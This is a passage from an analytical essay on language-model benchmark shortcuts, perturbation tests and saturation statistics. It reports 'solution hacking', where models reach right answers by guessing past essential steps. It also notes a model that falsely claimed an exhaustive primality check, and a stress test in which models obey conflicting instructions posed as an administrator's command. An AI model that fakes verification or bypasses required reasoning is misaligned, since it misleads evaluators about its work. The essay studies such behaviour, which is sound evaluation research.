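Some of these rules are not really shortcuts. If an apple ends up in the drawer, "the drawer" is the right answer to where the apple really is. The listed ToMi rules cover questions about the facts of the story, which can serve as a control, but not questions about beliefs. ExploreToM's room rule is similar, since a story with one room leaves nothing to work out. These rules do show that a large part of the average score has nothing to do with theory of mind. That is a real fault, but a different one from having belief questions that can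 be answered with a trick.

ToMi and Hi-ToM are fully templated. The supplement to *Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering*, by Le, Boureau and Nickel, gives pseudo-code for ToMi's generator, which discards stories until true beliefs, false beliefs and second-order false beliefs are equally common. In ExploreToM, a program builds the plot and tracks the beliefs, and a language model can then turn the plot into fuller prose. FANToM and ToMATO each consist of conversations written by a language model, and OpenToM consists of stories written by one. The four datasets that passed the audit were ToMATO, OpenToM, MMToM and MuMA-ToM. The last two combine text with videos of simulated households, so they also rely heavily on programs, which shows that a program-generated dataset doesn't necessarily fail.

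Zhong and colleagues think the kind of question matters more. Questions that only require tracking objects and people tend to have shortcuts, while questions about intentions are more robust. With eight datasets, this is a reasonable guess rather than a finding. Rules about intentions may also be harder for a language model to generate. The researchers estimate that their method finds about 80% of simple shortcuts and accept that some may remain in the datasets that passed.

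### Trying out the Hi-ToM rule

Hi-ToM is the most serious case, because its rule covers the belief questions. *HI-TOM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) adapted Nematzadeh's generator to produce stories about five people who enter a room, sometimes move an object, and leave one at a time. Each story has five questions, starting with "Where is the object really?" Each later question adds one person, up to a fourth-order question about where one person thinks a second thinks a third thinks a fourth thinks the object is. The benchmark is still used in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), which puts chance at 6.7% because each question has 15 options.

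Hi-ToM's designers spread the correct answers across the story, with between 18.8% and 28.7% in each quarter, so a rule such as "name the last container" does badly. The rule in the audit still works because the position it picks depends on who is in the question. It scores 95% overall and 99% on third- and fourth-order questions. Zhong and colleagues looked for this rule after a model they had trained on Hi-ToM scored higher on third- and fourth-order questions than on first- and second-order ones, which should have been easier. The BERT model's accuracy had similarly risen with the depth of the puzzle.

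The rule is worth trying on a story. This one shortens an example from He and colleagues and leaves out the misleading claims that some of the characters make at the end:

*Emma, Charlotte, Benjamin, Aiden and Isabella are in a workshop, and a pear is in the red chest. Emma moves the pear to the blue suitcase and leaves. Charlotte and Benjamin leave. Aiden moves the pear to the blue crate and leaves. Isabella moves it back to the red chest and leaves.*

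Suppose the question is where Emma thinks Isabella thinks the pear is. Emma is the outermost person, and the pear was in the blue suitcase when she left, so the rule gives "blue suitcase". This is correct because Emma has no reason to think anything changed. But if the question is where Isabella thinks Emma thinks the pear is, the rule gives "red chest", which is wrong because Isabella saw Emma leave while the pear was in the suitcase.

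A small repair makes the rule work for both questions. The answer is always the place where the object was when the first of the people named in the question left. That person assumes that nothing has moved since, and everybody who stayed behind knows it. If *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ are the times at which the *n* people left, the answer is the object's location at

min(*t*₁, …, *t*ₙ)

however deeply the question nests them.

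The 99% figure is puzzling because He et al. report choosing the people in each question at random. If so, the outermost of four people would be the first to leave only a quarter of the time, and the rule as worded should fail on far more than 1% of questions. Either the published questions tend to name the earliest leaver first, or the audit code did something slightly different from its one-line description.

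Like the longer rule for the Nora stories, the repaired rule depends on who saw what, so it is hard to dismiss as a trick. But it shows that a fourth-order question in this plot is not really a harder kind of question, because once a model knows when each person left, it only has to find the earliest time. A high score is evidence that the model keeps careful track of these times, and the term "fourth-order theory of mind" overstates that ability.

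### An available shortcut is not proof of use

GPT-4 scored 59% when He and colleagues tested it on Hi-ToM in 2023, so it was not consistently following a rule that scores 95%. Instead, it tended to ignore the nesting. Its answer to the fourth-order question matched its answer to the first-order question in 59.8% of cases, although the correct answers matched in only 22.2%. Across the four datasets that Zhong and colleagues flagged, their rules beat GPT-4o by more than ten points. They reasonably present this as a sign of how bad the shortcuts are, but it also shows that GPT-4o was not using them consistently.

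The entropy question with the bare 0 is a single-item example of the same point. Chandak and colleagues gave it, with all ten options, to Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The question asked for the total entropy change, which is zero for a reversible process. The model could have found the answer by picking the odd option out, but it tried to work through the physics. It calculated the entropy change of the gas alone, got 2.88 J/K, and chose the nearest value, 3.2 J/K.

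A high score is also hard to interpret, since a model that scores 95% may be following the rule or reasoning correctly. Items where the rule fails help distinguish the two, because a model that follows the rule should fail on them too, while a model with the target skill should not. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore compared language models' accuracy on items that their word-counting classifiers got right with accuracy on items that the classifiers got wrong. They found moderate evidence that models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Writer were more accurate on the items the classifiers got right (adjusted *p*-values below 0.1). They call the evidence inconclusive, because those items might just be easier. Changing the items gives better control. Perturbation tests edit an item so that the rule and the skill lead to different answers, while isomorphic testing restates a problem in a logically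 equivalent form.

In *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, the blogger shash42, a co-author of the choice-only study, argues that even an unused shortcut matters. Once a benchmark becomes popular, developers and training algorithms both optimize for the score, and sooner or later the easiest way to raise it tends to be the shortcut. Comparisons between models are distorted first, because one model may exploit the shortcut more than another and look more capable. The post recommends giving the data to a coding agent before release and asking it for exploits, which is close to what Zhong and colleagues did. The answers led shash42 to rethink one evaluation completely.

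### Reading the solutions

Current models usually write out their work, so the most direct way to look for a shortcut is to check the solution. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, looked for shortcuts in 3,528 solutions by eleven models to problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The problems come from olympiad-level sources, a physics benchmark and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions by experts. None of these sources is templated, so the results don't show how often models take shortcuts on templated items, though the same approach could work there.

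The researchers define "solution hacking" as reaching the correct answer while replacing an essential step with a shortcut that bypasses the skill the problem is meant to test. An unusual method is not a hack if experts would accept it. They also check whether the reasoning establishes the answer or only shows that a candidate fits some of the conditions. In one example, a model has to identify a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass. It recalls thallium sulfate, checks that the percentage fits, and stops without calculating the percentages for the carbonate (87%) or the nitrate (77%), which it was supposed to rule out.

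Derivation-adjusted accuracy (DAA) gives credit only for correct answers without a hack. If *C* is 1 for a correct answer and *H* is 1 for a hack, and both are otherwise 0, then

DAA = average of *C*(1 − *H*)

and the share of credited answers that were hacks is (accuracy − DAA) / accuracy. Some of the results (in %):

| Model | Accuracy | DAA | Share of correct answers flagged as hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
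| GPT-5.5 | 48.1 | 38.0 | 21.0 |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9 | 41.7 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 44.0 | 40.4 | 8.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0 | 33.1 | 21.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1 | 5.7 | 44.1 |

Of the eleven models, Gemini has the lowest share of hacks among its correct answers, at 8.2%, and GPT-4.1 has the highest, at 44.1%. The adjustment also changes the ranking. GPT-5.5 has the highest accuracy, but Kimi-K3 and Gemini both score higher on DAA.

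The reliability of these numbers depends on the detector, a majority vote of three language models. Ren and colleagues compared it with the judgements of PhD-level experts on 300 solutions. It caught 61% of the hacks the experts confirmed and wrongly flagged 17% of the solutions they considered clean. Because the detector missed more hacks than it falsely reported, the researchers treat all their rates as lower bounds.

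That doesn't follow for every model. If a share *r* of solutions are hacks, a detector with these error rates flags

0.61*r* + 0.17(1 − *r*)

of them, which is more than *r* whenever *r* is below about 30%. Experts found hacks in 35% of their sample, just enough for the misses to dominate. A model that hacked 10% of the time would appear to hack 21% of the time. The error rates can't be the same everywhere, because Gemini's 8.2% is below the 17% that false alarms alone would produce, and the detector flagged only 2.2% of solutions to easy textbook problems. The expert sample deliberately included many suspicious solutions, so its clean ones may have been unusually hard to judge. In favour of the lower-bound reading, a correction for the errors of an earlier, single-model detector raised the estimated rate for the three strongest models in mathematics from 31% to about 37%. Undercounting is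 therefore more likely overall, but small differences between models shouldn't carry much weight.

Reading solutions also can't reveal a shortcut that the model doesn't write down. Claude 3.5 Haiku described adding numbers by carrying the one, but its internal computation worked differently. A written derivation may be just as unreliable as evidence of how a model reached its answer.

The experts' and judges' idea of a hack is also open to dispute. In the paper's main mathematical example, the model had to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. It took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested the odd numbers from 200,130 to 200,200 for primality, and multiplied runs of six primes until one gave the right product. Ren and colleagues classify this as a hack because a numerical search replaced the intended derivation, and because the check shows only that the candidate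 matches the product.

This verdict looks wrong by the paper's own criteria. Every whole number above 1 has exactly one prime factorisation, so six consecutive primes that multiply to the given number must be the answer. In the thallium case, by contrast, other salts might also have fitted. Taking the sixth root is also sound, since the smallest of the six primes must lie below it and the largest above it. The paper's guidelines accept candidate testing when it is a legitimate method and the check is conclusive. The problem may have been meant to test a more elegant derivation, but the paper doesn't describe one. The verdict would be fair if the model had only pretended to test the numbers, as happened when another model claimed an exhaustive primality check on a number divisible by 23.

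The disputed category, numerical search, accounts for only 9.1% of the flagged solutions in mathematics and 1.4% in each of the other two subjects. Most of the rest are guessed formulas and answers, and the case for calling these hacks is usually stronger. The concept of a hack doesn't work for questions that test knowledge, because they call for recalling the answer. An early version of the detector therefore flagged 75.5% of solutions to such questions.

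Ren and colleagues also tried forbidding the shortcuts. Their strictest prompt required models to name their method in advance, mark each key step as derived or guessed, and give up if any key step was a guess. On hard problems, the average accuracy of three models fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, while DAA fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. More than half of the lost points had come from answers that the detector considered hacks, which suggests that the models needed those shortcuts to score. On competition mathematics, however, a milder prompt that required proof that the answer was unique raised DAA from 51.9% to 56.2%, because the models derived some answers that they would otherwise have guessed.

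## What happens when names, numbers and clauses are changed

A model's written solution may not show how it got its answer, so researchers also look for shortcuts by changing the question. In a perturbation test, they keep the required reasoning the same and change something that shouldn't matter, such as the names or numbers. If accuracy drops, they conclude that the model was relying on whatever they changed. This conclusion assumes that the new questions are no harder than the old ones and that the drop is too large to be chance. Both assumptions are open to question in the best-known test of this kind.

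### Five thousand variants of a hundred problems

By 2024, the GSM8K word problems had been public for about three years and had probably leaked into training data. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, a study from Apple, turned 100 of the test questions into templates. One of them, in shortened form, reads:

*NAME gets out X building blocks, Y stuffed animals and Z stacking rings for her RELATIVE. She then buys a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total to T toys. How many bouncy balls were in the tube?*

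The answer is T − X − Y − Z, which in the original question was 62 − 31 − 8 − 9 = 14. The researchers gave every slot a range of values and added conditions where necessary, such as requiring a division to give a whole number. They checked ten samples per template by hand and rechecked any question that fewer than two models answered correctly.

GSM-Symbolic generated 50 variants of each of 100 problems, giving 50 tests of 100 questions. It tested 25 models, from small open ones to GPT-4o and o1-preview, with eight worked examples before each question. Scores varied from test to test, by about 15 points for Phi-3.5-mini, and most models did better on the original questions than on the variants. Changing the names affected scores less than changing the numbers.

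GSM-Symbolic also adds clauses to questions. One question asks for the cost of a 60-minute phone call, with one rate for the first ten minutes and a lower rate after that. A harder version adds a third rate after 25 minutes, and the hardest also adds a discount on large bills. A separate set, GSM-NoOp, adds a clause that is supposed to be irrelevant. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama-3-8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

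Some of the scores (in %):

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | One clause added | Two clauses added | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 92.0 | 88.3 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 37.5 | 18.0 |

Phi-3-mini's accuracy fell more than any other tested model's when irrelevant clauses were added, and this drop is the source of the much-quoted figure of "up to 65%". Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that current language models cannot perform genuine logical reasoning and instead imitate reasoning steps from their training data.

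The scores fit that hypothesis unevenly. GPT-4o lost a tenth of a point when the names and numbers changed, and o1-preview did as well with two extra clauses as with none. The extra clauses add steps to the solution, so they are not a surface change. Arithmetic slips alone can't explain the losses they caused. In Gemma-2-9B's solutions to the hardest questions, 97.1% of the calculations were correct. At that rate, even a solution with ten calculations would have no slips 74% of the time, but the model scored 41.8%. Something besides the arithmetic got harder, as it would for a pupil who had to keep track of three rates and a discount.

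### How much information the variants carry

A model's results on fifty variants of one problem are not independent evidence, since a model that can't set up the bouncy-ball problem will fail most versions of it. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the open models. For 56 of the 100 templates, Gemma-2-27B got either all 51 versions (the original and its variants) right or all 51 wrong.

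Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people from one household. They correct for it with the design effect,

*D* = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

where *m* is the number of items per group and *ρ* is the correlation between items in the same group. Take 50 variants per template and, for illustration, a correlation of 0.3. Then *D* = 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7, and 5,000 items carry as much information about a model's general ability as 5,000 / 15.7 ≈ 318 independent ones. For a model that scores 80%, the standard error is 2.2 points, not the 0.6 points one would calculate from 5,000 independent answers.

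Generating more variants per template barely helps. With 100 templates and a correlation of 0.3 between results on variants of the same template, the effective number of items cannot exceed 100 / 0.3 ≈ 333. Ten variants of each of 500 templates would make 5,000 items, with an effective number of about 1,350.

If anything, 0.3 is too low. The published scores allow a rough estimate, because each of the 50 tests contains one variant per template. If a model's average accuracy is *p*, its scores on the tests should have a standard deviation of

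√(*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *ρ*) / 100)

Phi-2 averaged 41.4%, with a standard deviation of 3.56 points. If results on items from the same template were uncorrelated, the standard deviation would be 4.9 points. The correlation *ρ* is therefore about 0.48, and the 5,000 items provide only about as much information as 200 independent ones.

The formula also explains the variation that Mirzadeh and colleagues found striking. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, 2025) pointed out that the score of a model with a fixed chance of answering each question correctly would vary at least as much. They added that the spread should grow as accuracy falls towards 50%, so the wider spread on questions with more clauses needs no special explanation.

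The small number of originals limits the comparison between originals and variants. Both use the same templates, so differences in difficulty between templates largely cancel out, but each template has only one original. For a model that scores 80%, with a correlation of 0.3, the score on the 100 originals varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 3.4 points. A drop must therefore reach about 6.6 points to be statistically significant, however many variants there are. Mirzadeh and colleagues used a test that treats the score on the originals as exact, so even small gaps came out as significant.

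They later conceded that their results are not significant under the critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that somebody who truly understands a question will solve it every time, whatever names it contains. They give the example of a pupil who can do all grade-school problems and no high-school ones, and who scores 50% on an evenly mixed test without leaving any answer to chance. The objection is fair, and it makes the answers that flipped when only the names changed more interesting than the averages. Those flipped answers show that a model is unreliable, but they don't show that it had an advantage on the original questions.

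### The re-evaluation

Ivanova and colleagues, who had only the published averages, found that 3 of the 25 models did significantly worse on the variants and one, Llama-3-8B, did significantly better. When they tested one model from each of seven families together, the evidence for a general drop was weak (*p* = 0.047 with the largest models and 0.078 with the smallest).

Two of the four significant results may come from a mistake in the published table. Llama-3-8B and its instruction-tuned version have identical averages and standard deviations on the variants, although their scores on the originals are 13 points apart. Gemma-7B, one of the three models that did worse, also has the same variant figures as its instruction-tuned version. In the new run by Długosz and colleagues, Gemma-7B hardly changed (48.0% to 47.7%) and Llama-3-8B got worse instead of better (55.0% to 47.4%).

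Długosz and colleagues recorded every answer, so they could account for the templates directly. They fitted a mixed model to each language model's answers:

log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *a* + *bV* + *u*ₜ

Here *P* is the chance of a correct answer, *V* is 0 for an original question and 1 for a variant, and *u*ₜ is a random effect that lets each template *t* have its own difficulty. The exponential of the coefficient *b* is the odds ratio for variants compared with originals, which is below 1 if variants are harder. To judge whether the effect could be due to chance, the researchers resampled the 100 templates 2,000 times and refitted the model each time.

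The change was significant for 8 of the 20 models. About one false positive is expected in 20 tests at the 5% level, so eight significant results are more than chance would explain. After a strict correction for the number of tests, only Phi-2's result remained significant. The results also fit the limit of 6.6 points fairly well, since every significant drop was at least 6.9 points and the largest non-significant one was 7.1.

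The variants also contained larger numbers. In the bouncy-ball template, the total ranges from 100 to 500 and the answer from 85 to 200, so the generator could not have produced the original question, which has 62 toys and 14 balls. Ivanova and colleagues estimated from a separate addition test that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in this template right 82.1% of the time, compared with 86.6% for numbers closer to the original. That 4.5-point gap is most of the 5.9-point drop in the model's published score.

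Mirzadeh and colleagues had written that the range of numbers did not increase significantly. Długosz and colleagues checked this with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It was 0.12, so there is a size below which the variants have 12 percentage points fewer of their numbers than the originals do. The researchers then added up the logarithms of the numbers in each question and included the sum in the mixed model. Four of the eight drops were no longer significant:

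| Model | Drop in points | Odds ratio | Odds ratio after allowing for number size | Still significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 20.3 | 0.23 | 0.31 | yes |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 8.5 | 0.50 | 0.66 | no |
| Gemma-7B-it | 8.2 | 0.50 | 0.58 | no |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.9 | 0.43 | 0.40 | yes |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 7.6 | 0.33 | 0.59 | no |
| Llama-3-8B | 7.6 | 0.49 | 0.45 | yes |
| Gemma-2B | 7.0 | 0.42 | 0.49 | no |
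| Mathstral-7B | 6.9 | 0.47 | 0.49 | yes |

Larger numbers seem to explain a good part of Phi-3.5-mini's drop, but it would be too strong to say that they explain all of these four drops. Gemma-2B's odds ratio barely moved. Its drop was already close to the threshold, so a small change was enough to push it over.

The results still support a weaker version of the original claim. Of the 20 models, 19 did worse on the variants, and the average change was a loss of 5.3 points. The 19 drops are not independent, since the models all answered the same 100 originals and many are closely related, but the pattern is still unlikely to be due to chance. Scores would fall this way if the originals had leaked into training data, but also if the variants were slightly harder. The results don't support a conclusion about language models in general. All 20 models have fewer than 30 billion parameters, and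 Phi-3.5-mini still solved 79% of the variants, which it could not have done by reciting the original answers.

### When an irrelevant clause looks relevant

The statistical criticism does not apply to the results on irrelevant clauses, since Ivanova and colleagues found that all 25 models did significantly worse on problems that contained them. The open question is whether the clauses are really irrelevant.

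*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a March 2026 attempt to repeat the experiment. Apple never released the GSM-NoOp questions, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new distracting clauses for 945 variants, using the published examples as a guide. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 then answered the questions, and accuracy fell about as much as in the original study.

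A different model, GPT-5.5, then judged whether each clause could reasonably affect the answer. It accepted only 117 of the 945 clauses as irrelevant. One accepted clause mentions a bulk discount that doesn't apply to the quantity in the question. A rejected clause says that a review reclassified three of a basketball player's baskets as two-pointers, which plausibly changes the total. On the 117 questions with accepted clauses, the models lost at most two points, and none of the losses was statistically significant.

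This is strong evidence that recent models can ignore a clearly irrelevant clause, but weaker evidence about the 2024 results. The filter may have kept the easiest distractors along with the clearest ones, and a second auditor accepted 36% of the clauses rather than 12%, so the distinction between irrelevant and ambiguous clauses is unclear. The published examples from 2024 also vary in clarity. One question asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins if the buyer plans to donate some of each, and subtracting the donations is an understandable mistake. The kiwi question is much clearer, because a kiwi's size doesn't affect the count.

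Mirzadeh and colleagues also gave two of the smaller models eight worked examples in which the right solution ignores an irrelevant clause, but scores did not improve. If the models had merely misunderstood what the questioner wanted, these examples should have helped.

### Alice and her brothers

A much shorter problem avoids both large numbers and distracting clauses. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, used this template, which they first published in May 2024:

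*Alice has N brothers and M sisters. How many sisters does Alice's brother have?*

The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also her brother's sister. The researchers made four versions with numbers no larger than 7 and ran each at least 30 times per model and prompt. GPT-4 was right almost every time on one version and almost never on another. It averaged 48%, compared with 59% for GPT-4o and 51% for Claude 3 Opus. Most other models from that time did far worse.

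The control questions are the most useful part of the design. They keep the original first sentence but change what is asked about the family: how many brothers Alice's sister has (N), how many siblings Alice has (N + M), or how many girls there are in total (M + 1). The last has the same answer as the original question and requires the same addition. Models that almost always failed the original did well on all three controls, and the large differences between versions mostly disappeared. The failures therefore can't come from misreading the numbers, adding badly or not knowing that Alice is a girl. The remaining difficulty is working from the brother's point of view. It is still unclear why this is so much harder with some small numbers than with others.

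Reasoning models did better, but changes to the problem still affected their scores. On a version about friends instead of siblings, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 59%, although it scored 97% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Scores for OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini varied only slightly from version to version.

Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that leaked questions explain some of the high scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was nearly perfect on the original problem but did far worse on a new version that mentions both Alice and Bob. To show that a leak could have this effect, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on generated Alice problems. Its accuracy rose from almost zero to nearly 100% on most versions of the original, but it still failed the one with Alice and Bob. The experiment makes a leak plausible but doesn't show that one happened. The problem was published only a month before Claude 3.5 Sonnet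 came out, which left little time for it to enter the training data.

The design effect matters even more here than for GSM-Symbolic. At a correlation of 0.3, a single template can never provide more information than about three independent items (1 / 0.3). Repeated attempts show that GPT-4 was unreliable on this problem, but not how many other simple problems it would have failed. Nezhurina and colleagues acknowledge that their problems lack diversity.

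### Turning up the changes gradually

Most perturbation tests make one kind of change at one strength. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) changes the 100 original questions behind GSM-Symbolic in seven ways, each at five strengths. A language model wrote the changes, and automatic checks rejected about a fifth of them, leaving 4,473 questions. Six of the seven kinds of change keep the numbers and the correct answer the same, so harder arithmetic can't explain a drop in accuracy on those questions.

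The table gives accuracy in percent, with more weight on questions whose text changed more. The first row is ordinary accuracy on the unchanged questions.

| Change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0 | 94.3 | 89.3 | 72.3 |
| Paraphrase | 96.5 | 91.7 | 86.7 | 68.5 |
| Typing errors and other noise | 98.9 | 93.5 | 85.3 | 47.2 |
| Formatting | 98.5 | 94.6 | 81.2 | 73.2 |
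| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6 | 94.7 | 68.3 | 72.9 |
| Padding on the same topic | 99.0 | 93.4 | 64.8 | 77.6 |
| Conflicting instructions | 87.1 | 74.0 | 69.2 | 56.1 |

The two stronger models, both from 2025, withstood every kind of change except conflicting instructions. Golsefid defines a collapse as the first level at which accuracy falls below 80% of the model's own baseline, and neither model collapsed on the first five kinds of change. The irrelevant sentences had been checked for irrelevance, so this result agrees with the one for the filtered questions in *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*. Among the weaker models, typing errors hurt Phi-4-mini most, while irrelevant sentences hurt GPT-4o-mini even at the mildest level.

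The accuracy of all four models eventually collapsed under conflicting instructions, which ranged from a mild suggestion to use another operation to a command presented as coming from an administrator. A model that obeys such a command gets the sum wrong, but the error may come from following instructions, which is a different weakness from depending on familiar wording.

The seventh kind of change makes the question unanswerable, so the correct response is to point this out. When essential information was missing, the models flagged the problem at least 92% of the time. When the question rested on an impossible premise, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini flagged it in only 7 to 8% of cases and otherwise calculated a number. The prompt specified a numerical answer, which may have contributed to this, but the same models still flagged missing information.

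### From a drop to its cause

A drop too large to be chance shows that a model's success depends on something the edit changed, but finding out what takes another experiment. Długosz and colleagues asked the eight models with significant drops to write a short Python program for each problem, so that the computer did the arithmetic. With the ordinary prompt, Phi-2 had scored 60.0% on the originals and 39.7% on the variants, the largest drop in the re-evaluation. With programs, it scored 63.0% on the originals and 66.6% on the variants. The variants had the same new names and numbers as before, so a model that could only recognise old problems should have failed again. Phi-2 could evidently set up the new problems but was bad at calculating the answers, so its drop is weak evidence of how well it reasons.

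A drop can also disappear mostly because the model gets worse on the original questions. When the worked examples listed the given quantities before each solution, Gemma-2B no longer did worse on the variants. Długosz and colleagues suggest that the list helped the model keep track of which number belonged to which object. But its score on the variants rose only from 12.0% to 14.5%, while its score on the originals fell from 19.0% to 12.0%.

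If a model's score doesn't drop after an edit, the model may still be using a shortcut that works on the edited problems. Solving every variant of the bouncy-ball problem requires subtracting three numbers from a total, so a model that has learned to do this whenever the story mentions a tube of bouncy balls will solve all fifty. The rule about the word "think" in the Nora stories also still works when the names and objects change, and the designer has to change the plot to expose it.

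## When scores reach the ceiling: measuring saturation

Once several models solve every variant of the bouncy-ball problem, it can no longer show which of them is better. The same can happen to a whole benchmark. Psychologists see this ceiling effect in the MMSE, a short screening test for dementia on which scores bunch up near the maximum. *Adult Lifespan Cognitive Variability in the Cross-Sectional Cam-CAN Cohort* demonstrates the statistical effect by replacing every simulated score above 33 with 33. This makes the average too low and distorts the variance even more.

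Language-model benchmarks have no such cutoff, but differences in score still shrink near 100%. A standard method in educational testing measures skill by the log-odds of a correct answer, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). A one-unit gain raises a language model's accuracy from 50% to 73%, but from 99% to only 99.6%. On a test of 1,000 items, the weaker model makes 231 fewer errors and the stronger one about six fewer, which is too few to rule out luck.

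Near the ceiling, mistakes in the test also start to matter. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, 2025) sampled questions from fifteen popular benchmarks and inspected every one that at least one leading model got wrong. On most of the benchmarks, bad questions and wrong answer keys caused more than half of the apparent failures. The researchers removed 26 of the 300 GSM8K questions they sampled, including one that contradicts itself by giving ten stalls of cows at the start and twenty by the end.

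Suppose the answer key is wrong for 5% of a test's questions. A model that makes no mistakes scores 95%, and one that fails 1% of the sound questions scores about 94%, so errors in the key account for about five-sixths of its lost points. A score of 98% would be suspicious, because the model would have to match some of the key's wrong answers. Generating the key with a program avoids the occasional slips of human annotators, but a bug in the program's answer function spoils every item it affects.

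Some researchers retire a benchmark at a fixed score. Son, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *KAIO*, use 80%, because they attribute differences such as 85% versus 90% more to flaws in the data than to skill. By that standard, MMLU lasted about 31 months and GPQA Diamond, a harder set of graduate-level science questions, about 15. But on ten thousand sound questions, the difference between 85% and 90% would be much larger than chance variation. A hard test can also fail to separate models if it has too few questions. On the 44 mathematics problems in Son and colleagues' harder replacement, GPT-5 scored 62.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 52.3%, a gap of only about one standard error.

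### The saturation index

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* replaces the fixed threshold with a calculation. By its definition, a benchmark is saturated only when the top scores are statistically alike and close to the highest score the test seems to allow. If the scores are alike but not close to that maximum, the benchmark has stagnated, and a new kind of model might spread them out again.

The calculation uses the best score, *s*₁, and the fifth-best, *s*₅, both as shares between 0 and 1. The standard error of the difference between them is

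SE = √( [*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)] / *n*ₑ )

Here *n*ₑ is the effective size of the test, which the study sets to the square root of the number of items, *n*. Dividing the gap by the standard error gives the normalised range,

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE

and the saturation index is

exp(−*R*²)

The index is 1 when the top five scores are identical and approaches 0 as the gap between them grows. In the study, values of 0.7 or above count as high, and values of 0.9 or above count as very high.

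On a test of 10,000 items, the best model might score 0.99 and the fifth-best 0.97. The effective size is 100, so the standard error is √((0.0099 + 0.0291) / 100), or about 0.0197. *R* is then about 1.01 and the index about 0.36, which counts as moderate saturation in the study. If the formula used all 10,000 items instead, the standard error would be ten times smaller, *R* would be about 10, and the index would be practically zero, meaning the benchmark is not saturated.

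If the items are independent, the full item count is the right one to use. The models made 100 and 300 errors, and chance can't explain a threefold difference with counts this large. On a million similar cases, one model could be expected to make about 10,000 errors and the other about 30,000.

The study uses the square root for a practical reason. Its benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and with raw counts the largest would have tiny standard errors and therefore very low indices. The choice is understandable, but the square root does not estimate how much information the items carry. Clustering is a better reason to shrink the count, though it rarely justifies shrinking it this much. If the 10,000 items were 100 variants of each of 100 templates, with a correlation of 0.3 within each template, the effective size would be about 326 and the index 0.04.

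The formula also treats the two scores as coming from separate tests, although both models answer the same items. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, describe the paired alternative, which takes the difference between the models on each item and computes the standard error of the average difference. If the best model's 100 errors were all among the other model's 300, the index in the example would be 0.13 instead of 0.36, even with an effective size of 100. This calculation requires per-item results, which a leaderboard that lists only averages doesn't provide.

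The formula fails for a perfect score, because a score of 1 makes *s*(1 − *s*) zero, which implies no uncertainty. Bowyer and colleagues recommend other methods for small tests, such as the Wilson interval, which runs from 96.3% to 100% for a model that gets 100 out of 100 items right. The saturation study adds a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, but this doesn't account for the uncertainty in a perfect score.

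Its published examples show how much depends on the effective size. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench are general and programming tests with regularly updated questions, and TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The last column puts the full number of items into the same formula:

| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth, in points | *R* | Index | Index with the full number of items |
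|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.00 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 1.23 | 0.22 | 0.00 |

The two versions of the index rank the benchmarks in the study similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% of benchmarks fall into the same one of five bins under both. The index is therefore reasonable for ranking benchmarks by how tightly their top scores cluster, but a label such as "high saturation" depends heavily on the choice of exponent.

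The labels also fit poorly with the study's own significance rule, which treats scores as alike when *R* is at most 1.96, equivalent to an index of about 0.02 or more. By that rule, none of the five benchmarks in the table separates its top models. The study nevertheless says that Humanity's Last Exam discriminates strongly between models, and this is clearly right when *R* is calculated with the full number of items, which raises it to about 8.7. MATH-500 is the most secure case of saturation in the table, because its first and fifth models made about four and nine errors on 500 problems, a difference that isn't significant even with the full number of items.

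### Plateaus below the maximum

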